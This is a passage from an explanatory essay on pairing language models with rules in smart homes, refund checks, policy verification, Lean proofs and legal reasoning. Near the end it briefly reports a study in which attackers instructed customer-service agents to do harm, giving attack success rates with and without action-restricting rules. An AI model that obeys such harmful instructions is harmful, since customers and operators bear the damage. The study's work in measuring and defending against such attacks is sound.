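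Putting a reasoning field before the answer can be enough for a model to do as well in a fixed format as in free text. GPT-4o scored 17% on the hard maths problems when the format had room only for the answer, and 58.7% with a reasoning field added, slightly more than in free text. The worst arrangement was forcing an immediate function call, which cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 60% to 10%. A smart-home system could still use an immediate call for "turn off the kitchen light", which needs no reasoning. It is much riskier for a partial refund, where the model has to work out the amount.

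A more capable model or a format with more room reduces this kind of loss, so it is not a cap. By contrast, no improvement in the model can supply a command that the list lacks. Even strong models may lose some accuracy on very hard problems. In Fan's test, Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, but that is a difference of only seven problems and could be chance.

### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

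In autumn 2025 The Verge, a technology news site, described how Amazon and Google had rebuilt their voice assistants on language models. According to the extract in Briefly's *The problems with AI in the smart home*, the new versions, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, were meant to be more conversational, understand context and take actions. Amazon promised that Alexa would combine its information about the devices in a home with the hundreds of APIs, or software interfaces, that those devices already used. So the devices would still receive much the same commands, but a language model would now translate users' requests into them.

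In some ways, Alexa+ is clearly better than the old Alexa at turning requests into commands. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* describes a reviewer's use of Alexa+ at home since October 2025. The reviewer no longer had to say "turn on the kitchen sink light", because "the light over the sink" worked, and saying "it's really damp in the bathroom" turned on the fan. Alexa+ also accepted several commands in one sentence, which the old Alexa did not, and it understood the reviewer's five-year-old despite the pauses and repeated words.

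The new Alexa could also write rules. When a reviewer asked it to turn on the backyard lights if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, it created a routine that does this between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Setting this up in the old Alexa app took "if, then" statements and a lot of checkboxes. Writing the rule is a sensible use of a model, because the model interprets the vague phrase once and ordinary software then follows the rule every night. An owner who wants the rule to start at midnight can change it once.

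Simple, familiar commands sometimes became less reliable. In December 2025 a Verge reviewer, quoted in Briefly's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025*, said that since the upgrade to Alexa+, Alexa had failed to reliably run a routine for making coffee with a connected Bosch machine, giving a different explanation almost every time.

None of the reviewers could see inside the systems, so any account of which part caused each failure is an inference.

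- *Coffee.* The routine already existed and Alexa could run it some of the time, so the rules did provide the right action. The changing excuses suggest that the model didn't reliably turn the request into the command that starts the routine. A faulty connection to the machine could also have played a part.
- *A taxi to the wrong place.* When the Consumer Reports reviewer ordered an Uber, Alexa+ got both the home address and the destination wrong. It gave the correct home address when asked. The information was there, but the wrong address went into the command, and a schema accepts any address that looks like one.
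- *An invisible curtain.* For weeks Alexa+ did not recognise a motorised kitchen curtain that the reviewer had added to the Alexa app. Apple's Siri, which had not yet had its planned AI overhaul, operated the same curtain flawlessly. That clears the curtain and points to the list of devices available to Alexa+. A better model would not have helped.

The older assistants matched phrases to commands by rule, so a phrase that worked yesterday would work today. That isn't guaranteed with a language model. A model that got a simple command right 97% of the time would have an excellent score on most of the tests above, but someone who asked it for coffee every morning would go without about once a month, when the old routine had perhaps never failed.

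Google's assistant reached homes later. According to Automated Home, early access to Gemini for Home began in the United States on 28 October 2025 and included millions of households by December. The most recent assessment, *One Year In, Your AI Voice Assistant Still Can’t Do Its Job* (Cohen, August 2026), reports that the presenters of The Vergecast, The Verge's podcast, found Gemini for Home slower than the old Google Assistant and often unable to control devices it should have recognized. They also suspected that it might still be passing commands to the old Assistant's software. If so, each request goes through two systems, which would explain the delay and mean that a device could be missing from either one.

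Cohen's conclusion that neither Amazon's nor Google's assistant can reliably control a home is too strong for Amazon's. Cohen says Consumer Reports found the controls buggy, but the reviewer was complaining about those in the phone app, and counted the new voice control of the home among the best improvements. The evidence also consists of the impressions of a few reviewers in their own homes. Success rates for the same commands before and after the upgrade would be much stronger evidence.

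### Trying the fixed commands first

Home Assistant, a free smart-home system that people can run on their own computers, can translate requests into commands with or without a language model. Its built-in assistant, Assist, contains no language model and recognises a predetermined list of mostly simple commands. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* explains that by default Assist tries each request first and sends only what it can't understand to whichever model the user has chosen. Assist can handle "turn on the kitchen light" itself, but would send "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" to the model. Home Assistant gives speed as one reason for this order. Users can leave the model out altogether, or keep it away from anything they consider critical.

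Assist also passes its recent commands to the model. Someone can say "add milk to my shopping list", which Assist handles, and then just "add rice", which is clear only in the context of the first command.

Some invented numbers illustrate what this arrangement can gain. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests use a standard phrase. Fixed commands correctly handle 99.5% of those 80 requests and none of the other 20. The model correctly handles 97% of the requests that use a standard phrase and 85% of the others.

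| System | Standard phrases right (of 80) | Other requests right (of 20) | Total right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands only | 79.6 | 0 | 79.6 |
| Model only | 77.6 | 17 | 94.6 |
| Fixed commands first, then the model | 79.6 | 17 | 96.6 |

Replacing the fixed commands with a model raises the total by 15 points, but failures on standard phrases rise from 0.4 to 2.4 per 100 requests. That would fit the mixed reviews of Alexa+. Trying the fixed commands first avoids these added failures, so the total rises by 17 points. The fixed list does not limit the system, because the model handles whatever falls outside it.

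The arrangement depends on Assist detecting when it can't interpret a request. This is easier with a list of set phrases than it was for MYCIN, the medical program that recommended antibiotics for cholera, because a sentence usually either fits a phrase or doesn't. But if "turn off the light" fits a phrase in a home with two lights, Assist may still pick the wrong one. Because the request never reaches the model, a more capable model wouldn't prevent the mistake.

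## Rules that check what the model proposes

Home Assistant tries its fixed commands first and uses the model only for requests they don't match. With a checker, the model first proposes a result, and a rule then accepts or rejects it. Suppose a customer is owed a $49 refund and the model misreads the amount.

1. The model proposes a refund of $94.
2. The checker compares this with the payment record and refuses, because only $49 is left on the charge.
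3. The software passes that reason back to the model, which now proposes $49.
4. The checker accepts, and the payment software sends the money.

If the checker keeps rejecting the model's proposals, the system stops after a set number of attempts, and a person or a simpler component may take over. This checker rejects only refunds that are too large, so it would also have accepted $45.

### Yield and precision with a check

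Let *m* be the share of the model's proposals that are right, *a* the share of right proposals that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of wrong proposals that it accepts. (The earlier formula for checks used *a* for the model's accuracy, which is *m* from here on.) For a single attempt,

yield = *m* × *a*

precision = *ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of right proposals and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals:

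| Proposals | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right | 855 | 45 |
| 100 wrong | 10 | 90 |

The yield is 85.5% and the precision is 98.8% (855 out of 865). Without the check, both would be 90%. The check stops 90 wrong results and 45 right ones. On its own, it can lower the yield but can't raise it, because refusing a wrong proposal doesn't produce a right one.

Retrying can raise the yield. If the attempts are independent, 135 of the 1,000 requests go to a second attempt and about 18 to a third, which brings the yield to 98.6%. Precision stays at 98.8% because the ratio of right to wrong results accepted is the same in each round.

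Retries help less in practice because a model that gets a request wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. In the worst case, the model makes the same proposal every time, the rule rejects it every time, and the yield stays at 85.5% no matter how many attempts the system allows.

### How much retries gain in practice

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a model suggests a plan and a set of checkers reports any faults back to the model. One of the paper's tests was Blocks World, a family of puzzles about restacking blocks. Software can check a Blocks World plan exactly by simulating each move.

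GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of these puzzles. With a checker and up to 15 rounds, it solved 82%. If each of 15 attempts had independently had a 34% chance of success, 99.8% of the puzzles would have been solved. The paper also gives a figure of 12% for GPT-4 alone, but that is an average over several kinds of planning problem, so it isn't comparable with the 82%.

The loop did much worse when the researchers gave the blocks and moves misleading names, which makes no difference to ordinary planning software. GPT-4 alone then solved at most 4.3% of the problems, and the loop solved about 10%, although 15 independent attempts at GPT-4's rate would have solved nearly half. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the checkers and the model have the same roles whichever model is used. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that the checkers guarantee that accepted plans work,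 while the share of problems solved depends on the model's ability to come up with a working plan.

The same pattern appears with more attempts. Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each of a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions 100 times. The first answer was right 42.9% of the time, and the most common answer 45.5%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 82.8% of questions, so a perfect checker could have nearly doubled the score. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. But random guessing would almost certainly hit the right option at least once in 100 tries, so the model must have been consistently wrong on the remaining 17% of questions.

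Majority voting gained less than 3 points there, and InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reached a similar result in November 2026. In its benchmark of six ways to make a model's output more reliable, voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Rule-based checks did better than paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited the yield of the whole system. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an older experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, and then review its own solutions. The review made its results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct solutions and moved on to wrong ones.

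Telling the model why a rule rejected its proposal gives it new information, but the gain can be small. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked the actions of simulated customer service agents for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. They ran five Qwen models under three conditions.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly |
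|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.7% | – |
| Check, bare refusal | 68.9% | 5.5% |
| Check, refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | 9.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because some refused actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, have no permitted version. Others only needed an earlier step, such as asking the customer to confirm, and hints helped with those. Hints also reduced pointless repetition. One of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when refusals came without hints, and 144 blocked calls for 104 different actions when they came with hints.

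Software can sometimes make the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues replayed the refusals afterwards and found that 252 came from a wrong value in the request. For 88 of these, a search program found a similar request that the rules permit, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method, which satisfies the rules, but a customer who had asked for the money on a gift card might prefer to be consulted.

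### When a check is worth having

Suppose a correct result is worth *V* to the operator, a wrong one costs *L*, and a withheld one is worth nothing. Without a check, the average request is worth *mV* − (1 − *m*)*L*. With a check and no retries, it is worth *maV* − (1 − *m*)*bL*. The check pays when the second exceeds the first, which simplifies to

(1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)*L* > *m*(1 − *a*)*V*

The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the value of the good results that it blocks. With the same checker as before and a model that is right 90% of the time, the inequality becomes 0.09*L* > 0.045*V*, so the check is worth using if the harm from a wrong result is more than half the value of a right one. The harm has to be more than 5.5 times that value if the model is right 99% of the time, and more than 55.5 times if it is right 99.9% of the time.

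The same check therefore gets harder to justify as models improve, because it has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to block. For example, if a shop saves $5 by handling a refund automatically and loses $49 on a mistaken one, a wrong result costs it 9.8 times what a right one is worth. The shop should keep the check when the model is 99% accurate, and drop it or make it less strict when the model is 99.9% accurate. This doesn't apply to a rule that never blocks a right result, like Stripe's refusal to refund more than the original charge. For such a rule, *a* is 100% and the right side is zero, so the rule is worth keeping if it catches any errors and costs almost nothing to run.

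A withheld result often still has some value, which also favours checking. Suppose a clerk resolves every withheld request correctly, at a cost of a fifth of *V*. A false refusal then costs only the clerk's time, and each error the check catches ends in a correct result. For the model that is right 99% of the time, the break-even point falls from 5.5*V* to 0.3*V*. An operator with a cheap, dependable person to handle withheld requests can therefore use a much stricter check.

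The results from Sankar and colleagues allow a rough estimate of whether a real checker is worth using. Agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions in 28 of 1,390 conversations (2%) without the checker, and none with it. Agents using the check with hints completed 1.8 percentage points fewer tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. If that difference is real, the check would be worth using if a conversation with a forbidden action did about as much harm as a completed task did good. That condition seems easy to meet for a wrong refund or a cancelled flight.

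### Company policies turned into logic

Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks as part of its AWS AI platform. They are meant to catch false statements to customers, such as the login policy that the Cursor bot invented. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the checks work.

First, a language model translates the company's policy document into logical rules, which people can review and correct. Later, when a chatbot answers a customer, three models separately translate the question and answer into the same logical terms, identifying the facts the answer assumes and the conclusion it draws. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then tests whether the conclusion must be true given the rules and facts. At the strictest setting, the system approves an answer only if all three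 translations agree.

One example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission and use them for up to half the price, but then the senior discount drops to 25%. Tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for low-season admission, and the chatbot says no.

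The chatbot is right if the visitor buys no credits, since the visit then costs $35.75. But a visitor who buys $15 of credits for $9 pays $35.34 in total and gets in. The solver found this case, so the system did not approve the answer. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the answer, and both accepted it.

A separate question is how often such a check refuses good answers. An and colleagues tested it three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents. They compared it with other methods, including a panel of three language models that had to agree that an answer was right, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several replies from a model. The last column below applies the formula from the previous section to their results, for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

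| Check | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 7.8*V* |
| Amazon, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 6.8*V* |
| Three model judges agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 6.4*V* |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.3% | 21.1% | 1.6*V* |

At its strictest setting, Amazon's check approved few wrong answers but refused about 85% of the right ones. At 90% accuracy, going from one translation to three is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about 39 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of mortgage advice, but it seems unlikely for park tickets.

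With a single translation, the check did about as well as the panel of model judges. The solver's logic is exact, but a model still has to translate the answer, and a mistranslation can make a wrong answer look valid or a right one look unsupported. Models can also miss the same errors. *Beyond Self-Checking*, which had models check one another's answers to very hard exam questions, reports a correlation of 0.77 between a model and a checker from the same family, compared with 0.54 for a checker from another family. A designer who uses several models to translate or judge should therefore pick them from different families.

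AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That is hard to reconcile with a check that accepted only 14.9% of correct responses. The closest figure in the research paper is 99.4%, for what An and colleagues call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A check that refused everything would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, but argue that in a regulated industry a refusal only means that the chatbot revises its answer or a person takes over. This is reasonable up to a point, but if a chatbot is right 90% of the time, the strictest setting would hold back about 86% of its answers. If staff had to handle all of those, the chatbot would save them little work.

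Nobody had reviewed the automatically translated policies, which made the test harder. But the researchers made most of the wrong answers by mechanically altering right ones, which may have made it easier, since a real model's mistakes could be subtler.

Revision did help. On policies from six businesses, the check approved 9% of a model's answers at first and 46% after three rounds of feedback. Much depended on the reason for the refusal:

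- If the answer contradicted the policy, the model fixed it within five rounds 83% of the time.
- If the answer was true only under some unstated condition, as in the park example, it succeeded 69% of the time. Often it only had to add the condition.
- If the three translations disagreed, it succeeded 25% of the time.
- If the facts in the question contradicted the rules, it never succeeded.

The last kind of refusal usually points to a fault in the rules, which rewording the answer can't fix. Ryanair's policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation turned this into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger who was denied boarding could get a refund, the check treated the situation itself as impossible. After people spent several hours revising the rules, the check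 accepted 20 of 44 right answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test was small, and the people revising the rules had already run some of its cases.

This is a milder form of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck in expert systems. A model can now write the first draft of the rules, and in one trial it turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules. People still have to decide what ambiguous sentences mean and find the exceptions the draft missed. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools that reduce this work, and says the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

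Overly broad rules can limit what a system does even when they are checked perfectly. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change anything. When someone directly instructed the agent to do harm, the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the agents also completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. Even a more capable model could not have completed the tasks that required changing a record under these rules. The telecoms tasks rarely required such changes, and there the same rules cut the success rate of attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% without reducing the share of legitimate tasks completed. The check also covered only actions. In customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the text of the reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without the check.

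Some systems express their rules in logic but don't enforce them. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025), in *VERAFI*, translated accounting and securities rules into logic and put them in the instructions of a model that answers financial questions. This raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. But the system doesn't reject answers that break a rule, so the rules don't guarantee a minimum level of reliability.

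### Lean and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Mathematics provides the clearest case of rules that guarantee correctness without limiting what the model can achieve. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write a proof in enough detail for a small core program, the kernel, to check every step. If the kernel works as intended, it accepts no invalid proof, so it is a *sound* checker and *b* is zero.

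In November 2026, Lean accepted an AI system's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. OpenAI released the disproof on 24 November. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, which has six faces, you can walk from any corner to any other along at most three edges. The conjecture held that the number of edges needed grows no faster than some polynomial as shapes gain faces and dimensions. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in her field.

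Lean's rules define only which steps may follow from which. They did not contain the disproof or any hint of where to look for it, so the AI system was free to try any idea, and a bad one wasted only computing time. These few fixed rules, which people wrote with no particular theorem in mind, certified a result that no mathematician had managed to find, so the argument that a hybrid system is only as good as its rules fails here.

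Soundness matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a hard problem has an independent 1% chance of success. With a sound checker that accepts every correct proof, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing a proof, and every accepted proof is correct. With the checker from the refund example, which accepts 10% of wrong proposals, about 91% of accepted results would be wrong. Even if the checker accepted only one wrong proposal in a thousand, about 9% of accepted results would be wrong. A checker good enough to screen a strong model's output can therefore be useless for guiding a long search.

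*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) makes a related argument against replacing the kernel with a trained model that judges proofs. According to the paper, even strong judges of this kind wrongly accept more than 1% of invalid results, which is the limit it sets. By contrast, it cites a system that solved 95.08% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of formal mathematics problems, with Lean certifying every accepted step.

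### Why few tasks have a sound checker

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but people must check that the statement matches what they mean. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, because the statement is short compared with the proof and experts can read it closely. Most requests to a business have no such statement. For example, the payment record for the two $49 tickets doesn't show whether the customer meant to buy both.

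When a request is translated into logic, software can easily check that the formula is well formed, but checking that it means the same as the original sentence remains an open challenge, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026). Similarly, Sankar and colleagues proved that their checker applies its 45 rules correctly, but not that those rules capture the whole policy or that the software was right to record a customer's message as consent. In their tests, a model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes misjudged whether a message was consent.

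A test can also make checking look easier than it is. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) describes a travel planner whose checkers use the same constraints the benchmark uses to score plans, so a plan that passes all of them counts as correct on the benchmark. A real traveller may have other preferences, such as avoiding early flights, and may only realise this on seeing the itinerary.

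*Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers*, an essay by a specialist in software verification, approaches the problem through certificates, which are evidence that comes with an answer and lets someone else check it with little effort. A tax return, for example, sets out the calculation, so an auditor can check it against the few rules that apply without searching the whole tax code for a better strategy. Showing that one answer is right is usually much easier than proving that a system will always be right. But for many tasks nobody knows what a certificate would look like, and for others, such as proving long-standing conjectures, finding the certificate is the hard part.

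The essay also discusses what happens after the checker refuses a proposal. A mathematician can wait for another attempt, and a shop can ask a clerk. An aircraft flying itself through bad weather may have no time to retry and no safe default, so even a sound checker could leave it without a decision when it needs one.

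## Rules that make the decision while the model reads

When a checker tests a model's result, the model still makes the first decision. In another design, the model only reads a document and reports the facts, and hand-written rules make the decision from those facts. A bank could use a model to read loan applications and rules to decide who gets a loan.

The design suits work where the rules are already written down but the facts are in free text, such as insurance claims, university admissions and medical records. In *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports*, for example, GPT-4 extracts candidate facts from imaging reports and passes them to a rule-based expert system. With MYCIN, a doctor had to enter the facts in words the system recognised, a job the model now does.

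### One contract, step by step

Handschuh and colleagues give a small example program. Its document is a service agreement under Swiss law "between Beta GmbH (the Provider) and Acme AG (the Customer)".

1. The software sends the text to the model and asks what it states about the customer, the provider and the governing law. The model must support each statement with a quote copied word for word.
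2. Suppose the model returns three statements. One names Acme AG as the customer and quotes "Acme AG (the Customer)".
3. Ordinary software searches the document for each quote.
4. An acceptance rule admits a statement as a fact if the software found the quote and if contracts are allowed to establish that kind of fact. The customer and the provider both pass.
5. Other rules draw conclusions from the accepted facts. The example stops before this step, but a company could add a rule that the customer must sign any transfer of the contract.

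If the model overlooks the customer, the software leaves that fact "unknown" rather than false, and can ask a person. If the call to the model fails, the software records the document as unread.

The statement about Swiss law is true and the model can quote it, but it fails at step 4 because the program's list for contracts contains only the customer and the provider. The example is deliberately small, but a gap in real rules would also discard statements the model had read correctly, and a better model would not prevent this.

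The quote check catches statements the model invents, but not all of its misreadings. If the model wrongly names Beta as the customer and quotes "Beta GmbH", the software finds the quote and the rule accepts the false fact. Every later rule then applies correct logic to it. To catch plausible misreadings like this, Handschuh and colleagues describe asking several models the same question. Rules accept a reading that all or most of the models give, and otherwise mark the fact as "unclear".

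### Where the hybrid did better, and where it did worse

The largest St. Gallen experiment divided the work in much the same way, but used conversations instead of documents. The researchers invented intake protocols of 4 to 96 questions. In the hybrid system, rules chose each question, one model phrased it, a second model judged whether the reply answered it, and rules made the final decision. For comparison, a reasoning model received the rules in its prompt and applied them itself.

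| Task | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols of up to 48 questions | at least 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Protocol of 64 questions | 39 of 60 | no errors |
| Protocol of 96 questions | 31 of 60 | no errors |
| Protocols, model without reasoning | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Questions about 100 agreements | 0 of 6 complete lists | 10 of 10 questions |
| Extraction by a model with 8 billion parameters | 60% | 45% |
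| Telephone triage, first version | 274 of 280 | 243 of 280 |
| Telephone triage, corrected version | 274 of 280 | 278 of 280 |

The hybrid decided all 770 runs correctly across all lengths, so its true error rate on protocols like these is probably below 0.4%. The model alone did about as well up to 48 questions, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. Of its 50 errors at the two longest lengths, 45 were unsafe.

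The model seems to have made more slips per question once the protocol passed a certain length, since slips adding up at a constant rate would not explain that drop. A fatal slip on about 0.7% of questions would fit the scores at both 64 and 96 questions. But at that rate, the model would have got only about 43 of 60 right at 48 questions, and it got at least 58.

Rules can also make up for a weaker model. Handschuh and colleagues tried six locally run models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On single decisions, a model with 9 billion parameters was good enough for the hybrid, but none of the six was good enough alone. On the long protocols, the hybrid cost about as much as a model alone because providers discount repeated input.

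The hybrid's advantage on documents was largest for questions that cover many of them at once. On a portfolio of 100 agreements in 376 documents, a model set to low reasoning effort answered questions about single agreements correctly but never produced an exact, complete list. When the model extracted the facts and rules compiled the lists, all ten answers were right. Extraction cost 43.6 cents, and each question put to the model alone cost 1.2 cents, so the hybrid becomes cheaper after about 37 questions if answering from the stored facts costs almost nothing.

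The rules were unnecessary on an easy review of five documents. The model alone was right in all 12 runs, cost 0.28 cents a case instead of 0.72 cents with the rules, and took a third of the time.

The model with 8 billion parameters did worse in the hybrid because it often found the right value but couldn't copy the supporting quote exactly, so the strict quote rule rejected the value. If it read equally well in both tests, the rule rejected about one correct value in four. A model that copies accurately would not have this problem, so the rule doesn't cap performance. A simpler remedy is to number the passages and let the model answer with a number. In a hackathon project on company ownership, a model of the same size cited line numbers that software then verified, and it got 14 of 14 cases right. The project had no separate test set, so that score may overstate the model's accuracy.

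The triage hybrid first made 37 errors in 280 simulated calls, all caused by one fault that the researchers found in the second model's recorded judgements. After they corrected it in one place, the hybrid made 2 errors in 280 calls and 1 in 200 calls from new simulated callers. The fault may have resembled one they warn about in general, where a judging model replies "yes" instead of "answered" and the "yes" can be mistaken for the caller's own reply.

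### Who set the right answers

The score of 770 out of 770 is impressive only if the hybrid could have failed. Handschuh and colleagues don't explain how they determined the right decision for each run, but they class this study as an example of rules evaluating a model. They also advise deriving the right answers from rules, or by construction, before the first model call. So the right decision for each run was very probably whatever the protocol's own rules gave.

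If the scoring treats the rules as complete, the experiment fixed coverage at 100%. In terms of the chain formula, success = *c* × *t* × *r*, it set *c* to 1 and measured only *t* and *r*. Such an experiment can show that software follows a long protocol more reliably than a model does, but not whether incomplete rules would limit success.

Suppose a clinic's protocol for prescribing a drug omits a question about pregnancy, and a caller mentions that she is pregnant. The hybrid follows the protocol, approves the drug and scores a point, whereas a model that refused because of the pregnancy would lose a point.

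*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) tests whether spoken or typed commands to industrial machines are safe, and it acknowledges the same problem. A program that applied the rules directly scored 50 out of 50, but those rules had also defined the expected answers, so the paper calls the score "not independent safety validation".

The St. Gallen results have other limits. Most of the tasks were synthetic, most of the measurements used one family of models, and the rules ran on FrameX, an engine the researchers built themselves. However, the researchers fixed the designs and criteria of the main studies in advance and reported the cases in which the model alone did better. The comparison at 96 questions is still useful, but only to an organisation that already trusts its protocol and wants it followed.

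### Exception chains

Laws and contracts often require something unless an exception applies, and then make exceptions to the exception. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on such chains. One of their tests used an invented law on spacecraft crews:

- A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (*A*).
- People aged 60 or over are exempt (*B*),
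- unless the mission is orbital (*C*).
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case (*D*).

A person meets the requirement if *A* or (*B* and not *C*) or *D* is true. For a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, *A* and *B* are false but *D* is true, so the person qualifies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered all three times that this person did not qualify.

The model got 61 of 68 cases right (90%), and in the other seven it turned away people who qualified. Ten attempts at each of those seven cases produced no right answers, so a majority vote would not have helped.

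The researchers then wrote a prompt to address this weakness. It told the model to consider each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model now also approved 20 people who did not qualify, some with only 499 hours. Accuracy dropped to 65%.

This result comes from one prompt on one model. GPT-5.4 lost only one case with the same prompt, and by April, Opus 4.6, under the same name, scored 67 out of 68 with the original prompt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models cannot follow exception chains, but better evidence that a prompt is a poor place to keep a rule, because a correction for one group of cases can break another and the model that interprets the prompt can change without notice.

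The rule engine got all 225 cases in the full benchmark right, but the expected answers came from the same formal rules it was running. Simpson and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the engine, say this plainly.

### Tests with answers from outside

Simpson and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, which used LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions with answers set by other people. In the hybrid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case and the engine applied the rules. The researchers chose three LegalBench tasks because those tasks suited the design, and drew six more at random.

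| LegalBench cases | Hybrid | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | 96 | 75 | 88 |
| Six random tasks (850 cases) | 804 | 796 | 791 |

The hybrid had a large advantage on the chosen tasks, which combine several legal conditions. But the researchers had seen those test cases while refining their guidance for the model, which probably inflated the hybrid's score. On the random tasks, most of which ask whether a text contains one particular kind of clause, its lead was about one percentage point and could be due to chance. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was much larger, mainly because the standard prompt did not suit that model. On one task, removing the examples from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score from 54% to 93%, compared with 97% for the hybrid.

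The gain also depends on the model. On 94 questions about hearsay, adding the rules raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 77% to 90%, but raised the stronger Opus 4.7's score only from 83% to 86%.

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) used the same 94 hearsay questions and added two tasks: deciding whether a scientific abstract applies a given method to a given problem, and deciding whether a statement about eligibility follows from a clinical trial's criteria. The study tested eleven models from 2025.

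Hearsay shows how the work can be split between the model and the rules. Roughly, a statement is hearsay if someone made it out of court and a party offers it to prove that what it says is true. Suppose Arthur told Bill, in English, that Mary robbed the bank. His statement is hearsay if a lawyer uses it to prove that Mary robbed the bank, but not if the lawyer uses it only to prove that Arthur speaks English. The model identifies the statement, what it asserts and what it is meant to prove, and a rule then checks whether all the conditions for hearsay hold.

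The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the method finds. The hybrid averaged 79.8%, compared with 75.2% for prompting the model with a few examples. The hybrid found many more of the true cases (84.7% against 69.0%), but somewhat fewer of its "yes" answers were right (79.4% against 85.3%). Its F1 was higher by 7.3 points on scientific methods, 3.6 on clinical trials and 2.8 on hearsay, though the last two gains could be due to chance. Some models did worse with the hybrid, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, which fell from 74.4% to 58.3% on hearsay.

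To isolate what the rules contribute, the researchers kept the extraction step the same but let the model, instead of the rules, draw the conclusion from the facts. The average fell to 70.1%, below plain prompting. On clinical trials the score fell from about 74% to 55%, even though the rule there was a simple list of three conditions. On hearsay it hardly changed, probably because the difficult part is reading the text, and rules can't correct facts the model has misread.

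They also tested their method on a task it doesn't suit, diagnosing infections of the nose and throat from symptoms and medical history. The result is the clearest measurement of how much the rules can limit the whole system. The hybrid scored 14.5%, while the same kind of model, given a few examples and no rules, scored 97.9%. The model in the hybrid extracted the facts correctly, but the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, so the diagnostic criteria are not enough to determine the diagnosis.

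Better reading could not have helped the hybrid, because the model had already extracted the facts correctly. The examples let the model learn which patterns of symptoms usually go with which illness, but the rules had no way to use that information. If two cases with the same extracted facts can often have different right answers, the rules will limit the system however well the model reads. An operator should check for this before adopting the design.

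### Copying what needs no reading

Some facts don't need a model to read them. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns the logs of an industrial shift into summaries for the next crew. In the first version, the model wrote the whole summary from one prompt. Every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. A summary could omit pending tasks and unusual conditions without warning.

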